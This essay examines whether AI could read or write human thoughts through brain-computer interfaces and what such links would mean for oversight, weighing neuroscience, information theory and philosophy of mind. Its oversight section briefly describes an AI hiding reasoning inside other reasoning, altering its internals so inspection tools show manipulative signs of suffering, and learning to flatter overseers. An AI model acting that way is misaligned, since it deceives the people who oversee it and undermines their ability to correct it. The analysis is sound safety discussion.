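# Whether AI could read human thoughts, and what thought-level communication would mean for oversight

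## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

A brain–computer interface (BCI) is a device that records brain activity for a computer, sends signals into the brain, or does both. Most clinical work on BCIs aims to restore movement or communication to people who have lost them. Some people expect later devices to let a person and an advanced AI exchange thoughts directly, faster than speech. Such thought-level communication would carry the internal states of the brain or of the AI model instead of words, images or gestures. The worry is that the person could not understand or filter what passes, and that nobody else could monitor it.

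### Where the idea comes from

Elon Musk has made the best-known case for such a link. In 2017 he explained his new company, Neuralink, to the writer Tim Urban, who published their conversations in the Wait But Why essay *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*. Neuralink planned to start with a medical product, and hoped to treat certain severe brain injuries within about four years, according to Toh's *Elon Musk Outlines His Mission to Link Human Brains With Computers* (2017).

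Musk argued that speech loses detail because a speaker compresses a concept into words and the listener has to decompress them. Two people with brain interfaces could skip the words, he said, and so could a person and an AI. He wanted this faster link partly as a safety measure, so that people could merge with AI systems and not fall behind them. Musk therefore saw the speed and wordlessness that now cause worry as a large part of the remedy. In the same essay, Urban warned that an attacker who broke into such a device might change a person's thoughts or vote without the person ever knowing.

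Later discussion took place largely on internet forums. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, the pseudonymous writer niplav looked for a proper written argument that BCIs would help keep AI systems in line with human interests, asked other forum users for one, and found nothing adequate. niplav distinguishes between an AI that can only read from a brain and one that can also write to it, and suggests that very capable AI systems might work with "increasingly alien abstractions", which somebody would have to translate into human concepts.

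### The four premises

The worry depends on four premises:

1. An AI could read a person's thoughts.
2. An AI could put thought-like content into a person.
3. The exchange would be too fast, or too foreign in form, for that person to understand or filter.
4. No monitor could read it either.

No single paper appears to argue for all four premises, and the list draws on several sources. The closest to a full treatment is a perspective article, *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), in which Jiang considers how much a better interface could speed up meaningful human communication and doubts that the gains could reach several orders of magnitude. The article does not address whether a device could write facts or abstract concepts into a brain, which is central to premise 2, and it does not discuss outside monitors.

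Any one of the premises can be false while the others are true. For example, an AI that could read thoughts but not write them would learn a great deal about a person but could not put anything into the person's mind through the device. Premise 3 also combines two problems, the speed of the exchange and its unfamiliar form. If the only problem is speed, studying a recording afterwards would help, though it might be too late to stop anything. If the form is unfamiliar, a recording is useless without a translator, a model that turns brain activity or an AI's internal states into something like plain language.

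Premise 4 has the least direct support. According to *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Human Thought* (2025), private companies or states could hold the model, the data and the BCI as one closed system, which would make outside audits nearly impossible. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on an MIT website, objects that neither patients nor clinicians can inspect why an AI-controlled brain stimulator delivers stimulation. These are serious problems of access and explanation, but they do not establish the strong form of premise 4, which requires that a monitor with a full copy of the signals and the model would still be unable to read the exchange.

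### Reading, writing and the ways of recording

*Brain-computer interface* (Jain, Raveendran and colleagues, 2026), a review for clinicians, adopts a definition in which a BCI measures brain activity and converts it, almost in real time, into useful output. Under this definition, a BCI may also modify brain activity by targeted stimulation.

Reading, or decoding, means inferring words, images or intentions from recorded brain activity. The device first cleans the signal, then extracts features that track what the user is doing, such as the strength of a brain rhythm. A mathematical model detects patterns in those features, and a last step turns the patterns into a command or a word. The user sees the result and adjusts, so their brain activity changes with practice.

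Writing, or stimulation, means changing brain activity from outside, for example with small electric currents. Some devices both read and write. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes adaptive stimulators for Parkinson's disease, which track a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second deep in the brain and adjust the current in response. These devices link a brain and a computer in both directions, but they don't transmit anything resembling a thought.

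What a machine can read depends first on what its sensors pick up. The main sensing methods differ in resolution by several orders of magnitude.

| Method | Position of the sensors | What it measures | Detail in space | Detail in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | On the scalp | Voltage, averaged over tens of millions of neurons | Centimetres | Milliseconds |
| Magnetoencephalography (MEG) | Around the head | Magnetic fields from the neurons' currents | Millimetres | Milliseconds |
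| Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) | In a large scanner | Changes in blood oxygen | Better than EEG, across the whole brain | Seconds |
| Electrocorticography (ECoG) | On the surface of the brain | Voltage from about 500,000 surrounding neurons | Millimetres | Milliseconds |
| Intracortical electrodes | Inside the cortex, the brain's outer layer | Firing of single neurons and small groups | Single neurons | Milliseconds or finer |

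EEG is cheap and portable. A cap has between 20 and 256 electrodes, according to *Statistical Opportunities in Neuroimaging* (2026). *Bio-robotics research for non-invasive myoelectric neural interfaces for upper-limb prosthetic control* reports that each electrode picks up the combined signals of tens of millions of neurons. Tissue and skull blur these signals before they reach the electrode. MEG needs super-cooled sensors and an elaborate installation. *Shape-changing electrode array for minimally invasive large-scale intracranial brain activity mapping* puts the limit of spatial resolution at centimetres for EEG and millimetres for MEG.

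fMRI does not measure the firing of neurons at all. It tracks the blood supply that follows the firing, and Jain and colleagues put the peak of that response 3 to 6 seconds after the activity begins. A person can say a whole sentence in that time.

The finer methods require surgery. ECoG places a sheet of electrodes on the exposed brain surface. Intracortical electrodes go into the tissue and record single neurons, but only in a small patch of brain. Scarring, small movements and electrode failures can degrade their signal over months or years. The classic Utah array has up to 96 intracortical electrodes, and Neuralink's N1 implant has 1,024 on 64 flexible threads, according to *From Neurons to Conversation*, a 2026 review of speech BCIs by Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues.

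This trade-off bears on premise 1. Khajehnejad and colleagues note that the brain controls the lips and tongue from fairly compact areas, while word meanings are spread widely over the cortex. A small array can therefore record speech commands quickly. Following meaning at the same speed would require recording from a wide area in enough detail to tell one idea from another, which no current method can do.

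Fluent output also isn't enough to show that a decoder has read someone's thoughts. Many decoders use a language model to turn noisy guesses into sentences, and a strong language model can produce fluent text that depends little on the brain data.

### Bits and information rates

Arguments about "bandwidth" need a unit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A choice among N equally likely options carries log₂ N bits, so a choice among eight carries three. If some options are likelier than others, the average is lower:

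H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of option i. A question that gets a yes nine times out of ten yields only about 0.47 bits per answer. An information rate is the number of bits that a channel carries per second.

The 2026 forum post *telepathy is algorithmically easy* proposes linking people's brains through a translator. In the discussion, its author relied on a decoding experiment with 68% accuracy, but a commenter pointed out that the decoder only had to pick one of ten short phrases. A perfect pick from ten carries log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, however many words the phrases contain. At 68% accuracy, if the errors fall evenly on the other nine phrases, each pick carries about 1.4 bits. If each phrase takes four seconds, the rate is 0.35 bits per second, far short of telepathy.

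The measure of information depends on the task and on which outcomes matter for it. In Jiang's example of typing, pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not.

Jiang uses the same idea to separate three things that people call bandwidth: the capacity of the device, the brain states that a decoder can tell apart, and the information that the person actually selects and confirms. The first can be far larger than the third. For example, an implant that samples 1,000 electrodes 20,000 times a second each, at 10 bits per sample, produces 200 million bits per second. If its user makes one left-or-right choice each second, the user expresses at most one bit per second.

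Urban's essay has this difficulty. In it, Musk talks about improving on typing by many orders of magnitude, but a graph from the neuroscientist Moran Cerf puts thinking at 30 bits per second. At that rate, even a thousandfold gain would be possible only if typing carried at most 0.03 bits per second, or about one yes-or-no answer every half minute. Musk might reply that the graph misses a richer stream of thought beneath the one it measures. Jiang treats the size of any such stream as an open empirical question.

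### What counts as a thought

Inner speech, the words a person says silently to themselves, is only one kind of thought. It differs from attempted speech, in which a paralysed person tries to talk aloud but the muscles do not respond. Khajehnejad and colleagues describe the brain signals of imagined speech as weaker and more variable than those of overt speech, and not necessarily equivalent to them. Success in decoding attempted speech therefore does not automatically carry over to private verbal thought.

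A mental image is a picture in the mind. Musk gives the example of a bouquet of flowers, which he can imagine clearly but would need many words to describe. An intention is a readiness to do or say something, and people often drop their intentions. Jiang points out that a person may still decide against a word that is active in the brain as one of several candidates, or against an action in preparation. A device that reports such a state has detected something real, but not a message the person has chosen to send.

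Some thoughts have no words. Urban asks his readers to think of watching a film, when the viewer's head is full of reactions but probably has no spoken commentary running alongside them. Researchers can test a speech decoder against a sentence they asked the person to say, but nobody has a transcript of a wordless reaction, and the person's own description of it is already a translation into words.

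It also matters where in the brain a device records. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* distinguishes the motor cortex, where a decoder intercepts commands on their way to the muscles, from other regions that hold private thoughts, which it describes as out of reach of today's speech implants. Only experiments can settle whether the brain separates the two this cleanly.

### Filter, oversight and monitor

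A filter is a person's ability to hold back what they do not want to send, and to examine and reject what they receive. Musk assured Urban that a thought would leave the head only if the person willed it, just as people speak only when they choose to. That describes how a device should work, but an electrode records whatever activity is near it, so another mechanism must separate what the person wants to send from everything else. Jiang treats this step as a condition of communication, because a state counts as the user's expression only after the user has selected, recognised and authorised it. The telepathy post likewise proposes a decoder that detects the intention to transmit, and says each person should control both what they send and what they receive.

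The receiving half is harder to picture. Urban and the novelist Ramez Naam imagined a device at successive levels of ability. At the lowest level, an answer appears as text in the mind's eye, and the user can still stop and doubt it, as a reader can with a written sentence. At a higher level, the user knows the fact but cannot tell whether it came from memory or from the network, and so has no chance to examine it.

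*Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (2025) attempts to express the limit in symbols, using Φ_H for the processing capacity of the natural brain and I_BMI for the processing per unit of time needed to consent to the link's activity. An external machine can add its own capacity, but consent still depends on Φ_H. The symbols are not measurements, and the argument cannot support premise 3 without actual numbers for human capacity.

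Oversight is people's ability to see what an AI is doing, judge it and correct it. A monitor is a third party, human or machine, that inspects an exchange from outside, perhaps using a stored record. It can work even when the person with the implant, who filters the exchange from inside, notices nothing. It would still have to work out what the person did and what the AI did. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes an AI layer between a user's brain signals and any action in the world, and predicts that the boundary between the user's intention and the AI's action will become almost invisible over time. An overseer who sees only the action would not know whether to correct the AI or question the person.

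### Which evidence bears on which premise

No experiment tests the whole claim, so the premises have to be judged separately. Theoretical arguments about whether thoughts have a form that a machine could learn bear on premise 1, as do experiments that decode speech, text and images from the brain. Experiments that stimulate the brain, electrically or by other means, bear on premise 2.

Premise 3 needs several kinds of evidence. Measurements of how much people can take in and check bear on speed. Decoding experiments can show whether people can hold back inner speech, and stimulation experiments can show whether they recognise an outside influence or mistake it for their own doing. The closest evidence on the foreign form of the exchange comes from AI models that reason or communicate without words. Experiments on these models also bear on premise 4, because researchers can try to read the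 wordless states, though no human brain is involved. Whether anyone would be able to try this with a real implant depends on who controls the device and its data, and the evidence on that is the record of existing implants and the laws that apply to them.

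## Whether thoughts have a form that a machine could read

Premise 1 requires that a thought leaves a pattern in the brain, and that the pattern depends on the thought's content in some regular way. Without any regularity, a decoder could memorise patterns it had been trained on but could not interpret new ones. Philosophers were debating this requirement long before anyone could build a useful decoder, and better sensors alone won't answer all of their objections.

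### Sentences in the brain

The most literal version of the idea is that the brain stores beliefs as sentences in a private code. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading* (1975), the philosopher Daniel Dennett asked whether scientists who cracked such a code could read a person's mind. His main example is Sam, a respected art critic who praises and buys his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know the paintings are poor and want to help his son, or love may have blinded him into thinking they are good. He would never admit that he thinks they are poor, so nothing he says or does will show which is true.

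Many people feel that Sam must have one belief or the other, and that a scientist could find it in his brain. The scientist would match brain states to the beliefs Sam admits to, work out the code, and then use it to read the beliefs he hides. Dennett calls this supposed code "brain writing" and sets six conditions for it:

1. It has a grammar, so that someone who has learned the code can read sentences they have never seen before.
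2. Different sentences differ physically in the brain.
3. The differences are plain enough for some detector to pick up.
4. The sentences fit the person's life, their known beliefs and common knowledge.
5. Some mechanism in the brain reads the sentences and uses them to guide action.
6. The sentences are mostly consistent with one another.

The fifth condition applies to any decoder, whether or not the brain contains sentences. Dennett cites research on a locust nerve signal that accurately encodes wing position. The locust apparently doesn't use this signal, because it flew just as well when researchers replaced the signal with random input. A scientist could decode wing position from the signal and still be wrong to say that the locust used it. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* likewise focuses on what the system itself can distinguish and decode. It argues that brain states have real content,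 and that this content is more than a convenient label added by researchers.

Dennett then argues that at least some of what a person knows must take a form other than stored sentences. He thinks the computer scientist Marvin Minsky guessed far too low when he said a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. A person who knows that salt is sodium chloride also knows that salt isn't green, that it is good on eggs, that a grain of it is smaller than an elephant, and so on without end. The brain has no room for an endless list, so it would have to store a core of sentences and derive the rest when needed. Deriving them requires knowledge of which sentences are relevant and what follows from them. If the brain stores that knowledge as sentences too, it needs a second part to consult them, then a third to consult the second part's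 sentences, and so on.

The sixth condition creates a problem for writing beliefs into a brain as well as reading them. Suppose a scientist rewires Tom's brain to add the false belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. When a friend asks whether he has any siblings, Tom mentions the brother, and the friend asks for the brother's name. Tom may then realise that he has no brother, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. Dennett says that in either case the scientist has failed to insert a belief. A belief needs many others to support it, perhaps indefinitely many, and the scientist would have to insert those too. In a footnote, he adds that Tom might instead unconsciously make up the supporting beliefs himself.

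Dennett suspected that the notion of brain writing was incoherent, though he admitted that he could not prove it. He found it much more workable for judgments than for beliefs. A belief is a standing state, and a person has countless beliefs at once. A judgment is a thought that occurs to someone at a particular moment, often in definite words. Judgments come one at a time, so a finite system with a grammar could represent any of them without running out of space.

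This exception is important for premise 1. An AI linked to a person's brain would learn a lot by catching judgments as they occur, even without a catalogue of everything the person believes. It might still not learn the truth about Sam, because his last private thought could be that he had fathered a great artist, and that thought could be self-deception. Dennett even doubts that there is always a fact about which belief Sam has. If he is right, there may be no real belief for the machine to find.

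Even if the brain doesn't store thoughts as sentences, a decoder could still produce sentences from them. Dennett describes a man watching a shell game, in which someone shuffles three shells with a pea under one of them. The man can say at any moment where he thinks the pea is, but it is hard to believe that his brain keeps writing and erasing sentences about it. He forms the sentence when somebody asks. A decoder could similarly put a state that isn't in words into approximate words.

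The third condition has held up least well. Dennett thought that brain writing would be illegible if its patterns were too diffuse for filters and other simple detectors, but software that learns from examples can now find patterns that no simple filter would catch.

### What a thought is about

A second objection would apply even to a perfect brain recording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* defines externalism as the view that events inside a person's body, including the brain, do not entirely determine what is going on in the person's mind. On this view, what a thought is about depends partly on the world outside the body.

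Hilary Putnam made the classic case for this in *The Meaning of "Meaning"*, published in the same 1975 volume as Dennett's essay. He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical make-up, which he abbreviates as XYZ. It looks and tastes like water, and the locals call it "water". In 1750 nobody on either planet knows any chemistry. Oscar, on Earth, has an exact double on Twin Earth, with the same feelings and the same inner monologue. When each thinks about what he calls "water", Oscar's thought is about H₂O and his double's is about XYZ, even though nothing in their heads marks the difference.

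Putnam also used his own case to argue that "'meanings' just ain't in the head". He could not tell an elm from a beech, and his concept of an elm was the same as his concept of a beech. Yet when he said "elm" he meant elms, because he relied on other English speakers who knew the difference.

Tyler Burge extended the argument to social conventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* gives the case of Jane, who suspects that she has arthritis in her thigh because she doesn't know that arthritis affects only the joints. Her belief is false. If Jane, with the same body and history, had lived among people who also used the word for ailments of the thigh, she would have had a different belief, and it might have been true.

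Rainey's *Neurorights Versus Externalism About Mental Content* (2025) uses these arguments against the idea that a device could read mental content the way a reader takes words off a page. The case is strong for brain data alone, but an AI could also have information about the person's surroundings. An AI that knows Oscar lives on Earth can work out that he is thinking about H₂O, and it may know this better than he does. A model trained on English text has already learned what English speakers mean by "elm" and "arthritis".

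Personal meanings are harder for a machine to read. *Good News from Neurology But Don't Get The Wrong Idea*, an article in Philosophy Now, imagines a device that has recorded all of someone's neural activity since birth. The article claims that even this device could show only that the systems for a thought about an oncoming red bus were active. It could not convey the thought's content, because that depends on the person's own encounters with the world.

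But the imagined device records only the brain. If it also had a record of the person's life, it could connect the brain activity with the events that caused it. If two people both think "my sister is late", the AI would need to identify each sister, and it may well be able to do so for someone who talks to it every day. This reply works, but it requires the AI to hold a lot of information about the person besides the brain data, and a mistake about the person's surroundings could lead it to misinterpret a thought it had decoded correctly.

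The objection also matters less if a reader mainly wants to predict what someone will do. *Content, Mental*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Brian Loar accept that thoughts have content that depends on the world, but say that thoughts also have "narrow" content that does not. Oscar and his double share the narrow content of their thoughts about "water". Both will reach for a glass when thirsty, and an AI could predict this without knowing any chemistry.

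Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, notes that philosophers have reached no consensus on the matter, and that only a bare majority described themselves as externalists in a 2009 survey. Premise 1 may not require a settled answer. Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs, in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, set out empirical conditions for mind reading and develop a metric for judging it. A metric suits Oscar's case better than a yes-or-no verdict, because a decoder that found his thirst and his wish for a clear liquid would have read most of what matters in practice.

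### Each brain's own format

Even if the content is in the brain, each brain may store it differently. Nick Bostrom makes this argument in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014). *SRG 4*, a post from an online reading group on the book, explains that brain–computer interfaces are one of the routes to greater-than-human intelligence he considers there. Bostrom thinks downloading large amounts of data from one brain to another is probably infeasible. Computers can exchange files because they share standard formats, but each brain develops its own, and the meaning of a concept is probably spread over a large number of neurons. On this view, a cable could carry the activity of a million neurons from one brain to another, but the second brain could not interpret it.

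In an earlier essay in *Brainstorms*, Dennett makes a related point about machines that recognise faces. Two such machines may work quite differently, so both can "believe" that they have seen a face before without sharing any element of design. An engineer who found the state that carries this belief in one machine would not know from that where to look in the other.

How serious this is depends on what kind of format a brain has. Dennett's essay on brain writing ends with the example of nine light bulbs in a row, which can show 512 patterns of on and off and so can stand for the numbers 0 to 511. One way to assign the numbers is binary notation, where each lit bulb adds a fixed amount: 1 for the last bulb, 2 for the one before it, then 4, and so on up to 256. Anyone who learns these nine amounts can read all 512 patterns.

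Another way is to assign the numbers to the patterns at random. The bulbs carry just as much information, but someone who has learned 500 of the patterns still cannot match the remaining 12 to their numbers. Dennett saw no reason why the brain must use a learnable system, and thought that at some levels it obviously does not.

If the brain's format for concepts is like the random code, a decoder needs an example of every thought it will read, and premise 1 fails for new thoughts. If the format is more like binary, differences between people's formats matter much less. The decoder still needs a training session with each person, but it can then read thoughts that weren't in the training.

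### A linear mapping between brain and model

In a 2023 essay that he labels as speculative, the AI researcher Beren Millidge claims that the internal states of brains and of large AI models are of the same type "up to a transformation", one that is probably mostly linear. He concludes that fairly simple encoders and decoders could connect the two, and that the only fundamental bottleneck is the bandwidth for reading and writing.

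An AI model represents a word or an image as a vector, which is a list of numbers. A brain recording is also a vector, with one number for the activity at each sensor. The set of all possible vectors of a given length is a vector space. A mapping from one space to another is linear if each output number is a weighted sum of the input numbers, with weights that don't change from one input vector to the next.

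Suppose that a very small model describes animals with two numbers, x for size and y for danger, and that two electrodes record activity u and v from a person who is thinking of the same animal. The mapping might be:

u = x + 2y
v = 3x + y

| Animal | Model (x, y) | Brain (u, v) |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | (3, 1) | (5, 10) |
| Wasp | (0, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Tiger | (3, 3) | (9, 12) |

The horse and the wasp are enough to work out all four weights. No training on the tiger is then needed, because its vector in the model is the sum of the other two and a linear mapping preserves sums, so the tiger maps to (5, 10) + (4, 2) = (9, 12). A reader who sees u and v can also reverse the mapping by calculating x = (2v − u)/5 and y = (3u − v)/5, which gives 3 and 3 for the tiger. Binary notation has the same structure, since the number is the sum of the lit bulbs' values.

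Bostrom's point about formats still applies to this example, but in a weaker form. In a second person, the two electrodes might respond the other way round, so that a horse produces (10, 5). The first person's decoder would then report an animal of size 0 and danger 5. New weights would fix this, and the second person could provide the data needed to calculate them by thinking of two known animals.

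Millidge suggests that concepts are arranged this way because it is efficient, though he says he is highly uncertain. If a direction stands for a feature, the distance along it can show how much of the feature is present, and adding directions combines features. A system that learns from large and varied data can then handle new combinations without memorising each one. He points out that users of image-generating models blend small add-on modules by taking weighted sums of them, and that the blends mostly behave as expected.

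This evidence is about AI models. For the brain, Millidge cites the general similarity between the cortex and large neural networks, but no recordings. Even if both systems are linear inside, a good linear mapping between them may not exist. For example, if a person's brain sorted animals by colour and smell and held no information about how dangerous they were, no set of weights could recover y.

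A direct test would give a person and a language model the same few thousand sentences. Researchers would use most of the sentences to fit weights that predict the person's brain activity from the model's internal activations, then test the predictions on the rest. Accurate predictions would show that the brain activity and the activations share some information about the sentences, though possibly only something simple, such as their length or topic.

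Such a test can also succeed when the recording doesn't reveal the thought, because predicting a brain recording from a model's state is easier than recovering the state from the recording. Suppose that only the first electrode works. The model still predicts its activity perfectly, since u = x + 2y. But the tiger's reading of 9 could equally come from a harmless animal of size 9, so nobody could tell which one the person had in mind. The scalp and blood-flow methods merge the activity of huge numbers of neurons, so they face this problem on a far larger scale.

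A realistic mapping also needs a lot of training data. If the model's vectors have 1,000 numbers and the implant has 1,000 electrodes, the mapping has a million weights. Without noise, fitting them takes at least 1,000 examples, none of which is a weighted sum of the others. Noise raises that number, although researchers can lower it by making assumptions about the weights.

If Millidge is right, premise 1 becomes more plausible, but premises 3 and 4 become less so. niplav expected advanced AI systems to use alien abstractions, whereas Millidge says deep learning does not create intrinsically alien minds. If a simple mapping let an AI read a person, a monitor with the same recordings and enough examples could also fit that mapping.

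### Thoughts without words and unfinished images

Fitting any such mapping requires examples, and a wordless thought comes with no transcript to use as one. Dennett describes several cases of knowledge without words. A child who adds correctly shows some grasp that the order of the numbers doesn't matter, but could not state the rule. A driver on a familiar road notices that something has changed, perhaps because a neighbour has painted the shutters, but could not have described the old view. Young children and animals have beliefs that they cannot put into words.

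These everyday observations make it plausible that some thinking happens without language, but they aren't measurements and don't show how much. A decoder limited to inner speech would miss all such thinking. Dennett also notes that people dislike how definite their vague convictions become when they have to state them, and a decoder could make those convictions more definite in the same way by putting them into words.

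Strasser argues in *Read-Only Brain Computer Interfaces will have little use for real-time creative work* that decoders can only learn to read thoughts that people can already express in some other way. A decoder learns from examples of brain activity labeled with what the person was thinking. A person can label a single imagined pitch by humming it, but can't reproduce the exact texture of an imagined orchestra accurately enough to supply the label.

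He adds that such imagined content changes from one attempt to the next. A decoder could learn to correct a constant error, but not one that keeps changing. He also doubts that the mind ever holds a finished work to extract. Instruments, vocabularies and brushes supply most of the detail, and the artist then spends most of the time making precise corrections. Someone may have a strong sense of an imagined painting without having decided what is in the lower left corner.

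Researchers may be able to get around the labelling problem by training a decoder while people look at pictures or listen to sounds, which supply the labels, and then applying it to imagined pictures and sounds. This works only to the extent that imagining something resembles perceiving it in the brain, which decoding experiments can test. A linear mapping might also decode thoughts that nobody could label, as it did with the tiger. But only the person could check such a reading, by comparing it with an image that may already have changed.

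Strasser's argument is about creative work, and he still expects decoders to handle "legible" thoughts. These are often the thoughts people want to keep private. A password, a name or an opinion of the boss is easy to put into words, and it stays secret because the person chooses not to say it.

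## Arguments about oversight when a person and an AI share thoughts

Even if an AI could read only the thoughts that are easy to put into words, it would know a great deal about the person connected to it. People disagree about whether such a connection would make the AI easier or harder to oversee, and they have debated this mostly in essays, forum posts and interviews. Because nobody has built the devices in question, the arguments depend heavily on what each writer assumes about the AI.

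### An AI that feels like part of oneself

In Urban's Wait But Why essay, Musk describes the future AI as a "tertiary layer" of the mind. The two existing layers are the limbic system, which produces urges such as hunger, and the cortex, which does most of the thinking. A hungry person says "I'm hungry" and doesn't attribute the hunger to the limbic system. Urban explains that someone whose AI has just solved a problem would likewise say "I got it", and that a disagreement with the AI would feel like an inner debate. He admits that he could grasp this idea only briefly. One night it made sense to him that the AI would be him, but the next day he was again imagining something he would talk to.

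Musk thinks that an AI is more likely to turn on people if it stays separate from them, and that slow communication keeps it separate. He also argues that if billions of people each had an AI extension, they would make decisions about the future together, and no single person or company could dominate the rest. He compares this to a world where everyone has Superman's powers, which he considers safer than a world with one Superman who might be a tyrant.

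niplav objects that the limbic system is a poor comparison, because it isn't a more intelligent system than the cortex with goals of its own. An advanced AI might be exactly that. The feeling of unity is also a fact about the person's experience, and it does not determine which goals the AI pursues. Someone could feel that a plan was their own while the AI behind it served its developer. Musk needs a separate argument to get from an AI that feels like the user to an AI that does what the user wants.

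His argument about power is stronger, but it holds only if there are many different AI systems that answer to their users. If one company supplied them all, the links would give that company access to billions of minds.

The plan also depends on timing. Musk told Urban that he did not want digital superintelligence to arrive too far ahead of a merged interface, and he estimated in 2017 that people without disabilities could use such a device in 8 to 10 years. MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk Promises Human-to-Human Telepathy. Don’t Believe It* rejected that timetable outright. By January 2026, at least 13 people had received Neuralink implants, all placed in the motor cortex, according to *Tech oligarchs on the brain* (2026), an editorial in a Norwegian medical journal.

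Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* reports that Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, has since described a more modest link. The user would imagine saying something to a language model, faster than they could say it aloud, and would hear the answer through earphones. Unlike with a tertiary layer, the answer would arrive as ordinary sound, so the user would know where it came from and a monitor could record it.

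### Following the AI's reasoning and learning from brain data

A 2021 forum post on using BCIs to get more data for AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people want) suggests that the technology could enhance people's intelligence, merge people with AI systems, or aid alignment by supplying brain data for training. niplav cites this division but groups the possible benefits differently and discusses merging in the most detail.

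On enhancement, niplav suggests a BCI might let someone look up facts during a conversation, or hold about 11 items in mind at once instead of the usual 7 or so. An overseer with these abilities could follow a longer argument without losing track of its beginning.

niplav's most direct suggestion for oversight concerns an AI that chooses its actions by what a human overseer would approve of. A person connected to it might be able to follow its reasoning in real time and spot undesirable steps, including attempts to hide one line of reasoning inside another. Suppose that a hospital asks an AI to reduce the number of complaints, and the AI considers making the complaint form harder to find. A manager who sees only the finished plan might read about "a simpler website" and approve it. A manager who followed the reasoning could object as soon as the idea came up. Burns, in *Scoping Brain-Computer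 Interfaces for AI Safety*, likewise explores BCIs as a means of real-time oversight and faster intervention.

This suggestion works only if the person can understand the reasoning they receive. If Millidge is right that a simple mapping connects brains and models, a translator might make that possible. But a translator that can turn the AI's internal states into human concepts could also display them on a screen, and then the BCI would add only speed. The AI might also influence what the person sees. niplav describes an AI that knows enough about human psychology and the inspection tools to change its own internals so that the tools show something manipulative, such as signs that the AI is suffering because people restrict it. niplav notes that this could also happen with an ordinary screen.

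Another of niplav's ideas is to use human thinking in place of the parts of an AI most likely to go wrong. For example, a person with a BCI would make the long-term plans, and the AI would handle only the short steps. This would give people real influence over the system's direction. But the system would have to wait for the human planner, so a competitor who left the human out could move faster.

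Using brain recordings to help align AI would require much less advanced technology. An AI trained on human ratings might learn only that a person approved of an answer. Brain recordings might show that the person also found it funny or slightly disgusting. Few people could rate an answer on a dozen such scales at once. The AI could use these recordings to learn in more detail what people value, and perhaps to reason more as they do. Participants in a January 2023 workshop listed several such uses. *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023* describes six groups of their ideas, including extracting human knowledge and understanding how human values form.

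Researchers would first have to work out which signals go with which feelings, and nobody knows whether the result would work better than asking people for a score from 1 to 10. An AI trained to increase an approval signal might also learn to flatter people, as it can with ordinary ratings. Of the three roles, this one is the least like an exchange of thoughts, but it avoids most of the objections to the other two because the AI doesn't need to be able to write to the brain and the volunteers don't need to be connected to a powerful system.

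### How much time a faster reviewer gains

niplav argues that most proposals for merging are really proposals for faster interaction. A person at a keyboard can already rate an AI's behaviour or inspect its internals, and a BCI would let them do the same things sooner. If no existing kind of interaction makes an AI safe, speeding one up won't make it much safer. The gain is also a constant factor. If a BCI makes overseers twice as fast and the AI then becomes twice as fast too, the advantage is gone.

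How long such an advantage lasts depends on how quickly the work grows. If the material to be reviewed doubles every T months, a reviewer who becomes k times faster gains

T × log₂ k months

before falling as far behind as they would have been without the device. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the material doubles every four months. A tenfold speed-up covers log₂ 10, or about 3.3, doublings, so it gains about 13 months. A hundredfold speed-up gains about 27 months. Each further factor of ten adds only another 13.

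The next table assumes a reviewer who can read 100 pages a day, and an AI that produces exactly that much at the start.

| Months from the start | Pages per day | Share an unaided reviewer reads | Share a tenfold faster reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 12 | 800 | 12.5% | 100% |
| 24 | 6,400 | 1.6% | 15.6% |
| 36 | 51,200 | 0.2% | 2.0% |

The table shows that the faster reviewer, with the device, falls behind soon after the first year but still reads ten times as much as the unaided reviewer from then on. This is valuable if the reviewer doesn't have to read everything. Suppose 10 of the 6,400 pages on a day in month 24 contain evidence of wrongdoing, and the reviewer picks pages at random. The unaided reviewer has about a 15% chance of finding at least one, and the faster reviewer about 82%. Sampling works this well only if a single page is enough to reveal the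 problem and the AI cannot predict which pages the reviewer will pick.

The tenfold figure is generous. If a reviewer spends a fifth of their time getting information in and out and the rest thinking about it, even an instantaneous link makes them only 1.25 times faster. In the same example, that speedup gains less than six weeks. Measurements of how much people can take in and check will show whether a reviewer could realistically work ten times faster.

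When Urban raised this kind of objection in the Wait But Why essay, pointing out that computers would still think far faster than people, Musk conceded that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but said it was a step in the right direction. niplav similarly grants that a large enough increase in the amount of interaction might change its character, but neither of them describes what the change would be.

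Others think that a merged system would stop being human in any important sense. A reader's comment under niplav's post quotes a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, which covers several versions of this view. Hugo de Garis argued that the computer half of a hybrid could have so much more processing power that the biological half would hardly count. Ray Kurzweil, who supports connecting brains to computers, expected it to let people keep pace with AI for only a couple of decades. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that the outcome depends on the method. An extension that works on the same principles as the brain and is added gradually might leave the person's values intact, while a link to a very different kind of program might change them.

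A faster link would also help people who are trying to make AI more powerful. niplav expects them to have the same access to BCIs as safety researchers, unless a company with a strong lead reserved its devices for safety work. *How might neurotechnology impact AI safety for good or for ill?* (Bain, McCay and Singh, 2026) describes a less direct route, in which neuroscientists use the additional brain data from neurotechnology to build better models of the brain, and AI researchers draw on those models. If safety research and work on making AI more powerful speed up equally, the overseer is no better off.

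### Access to the brain and the AI's incentives

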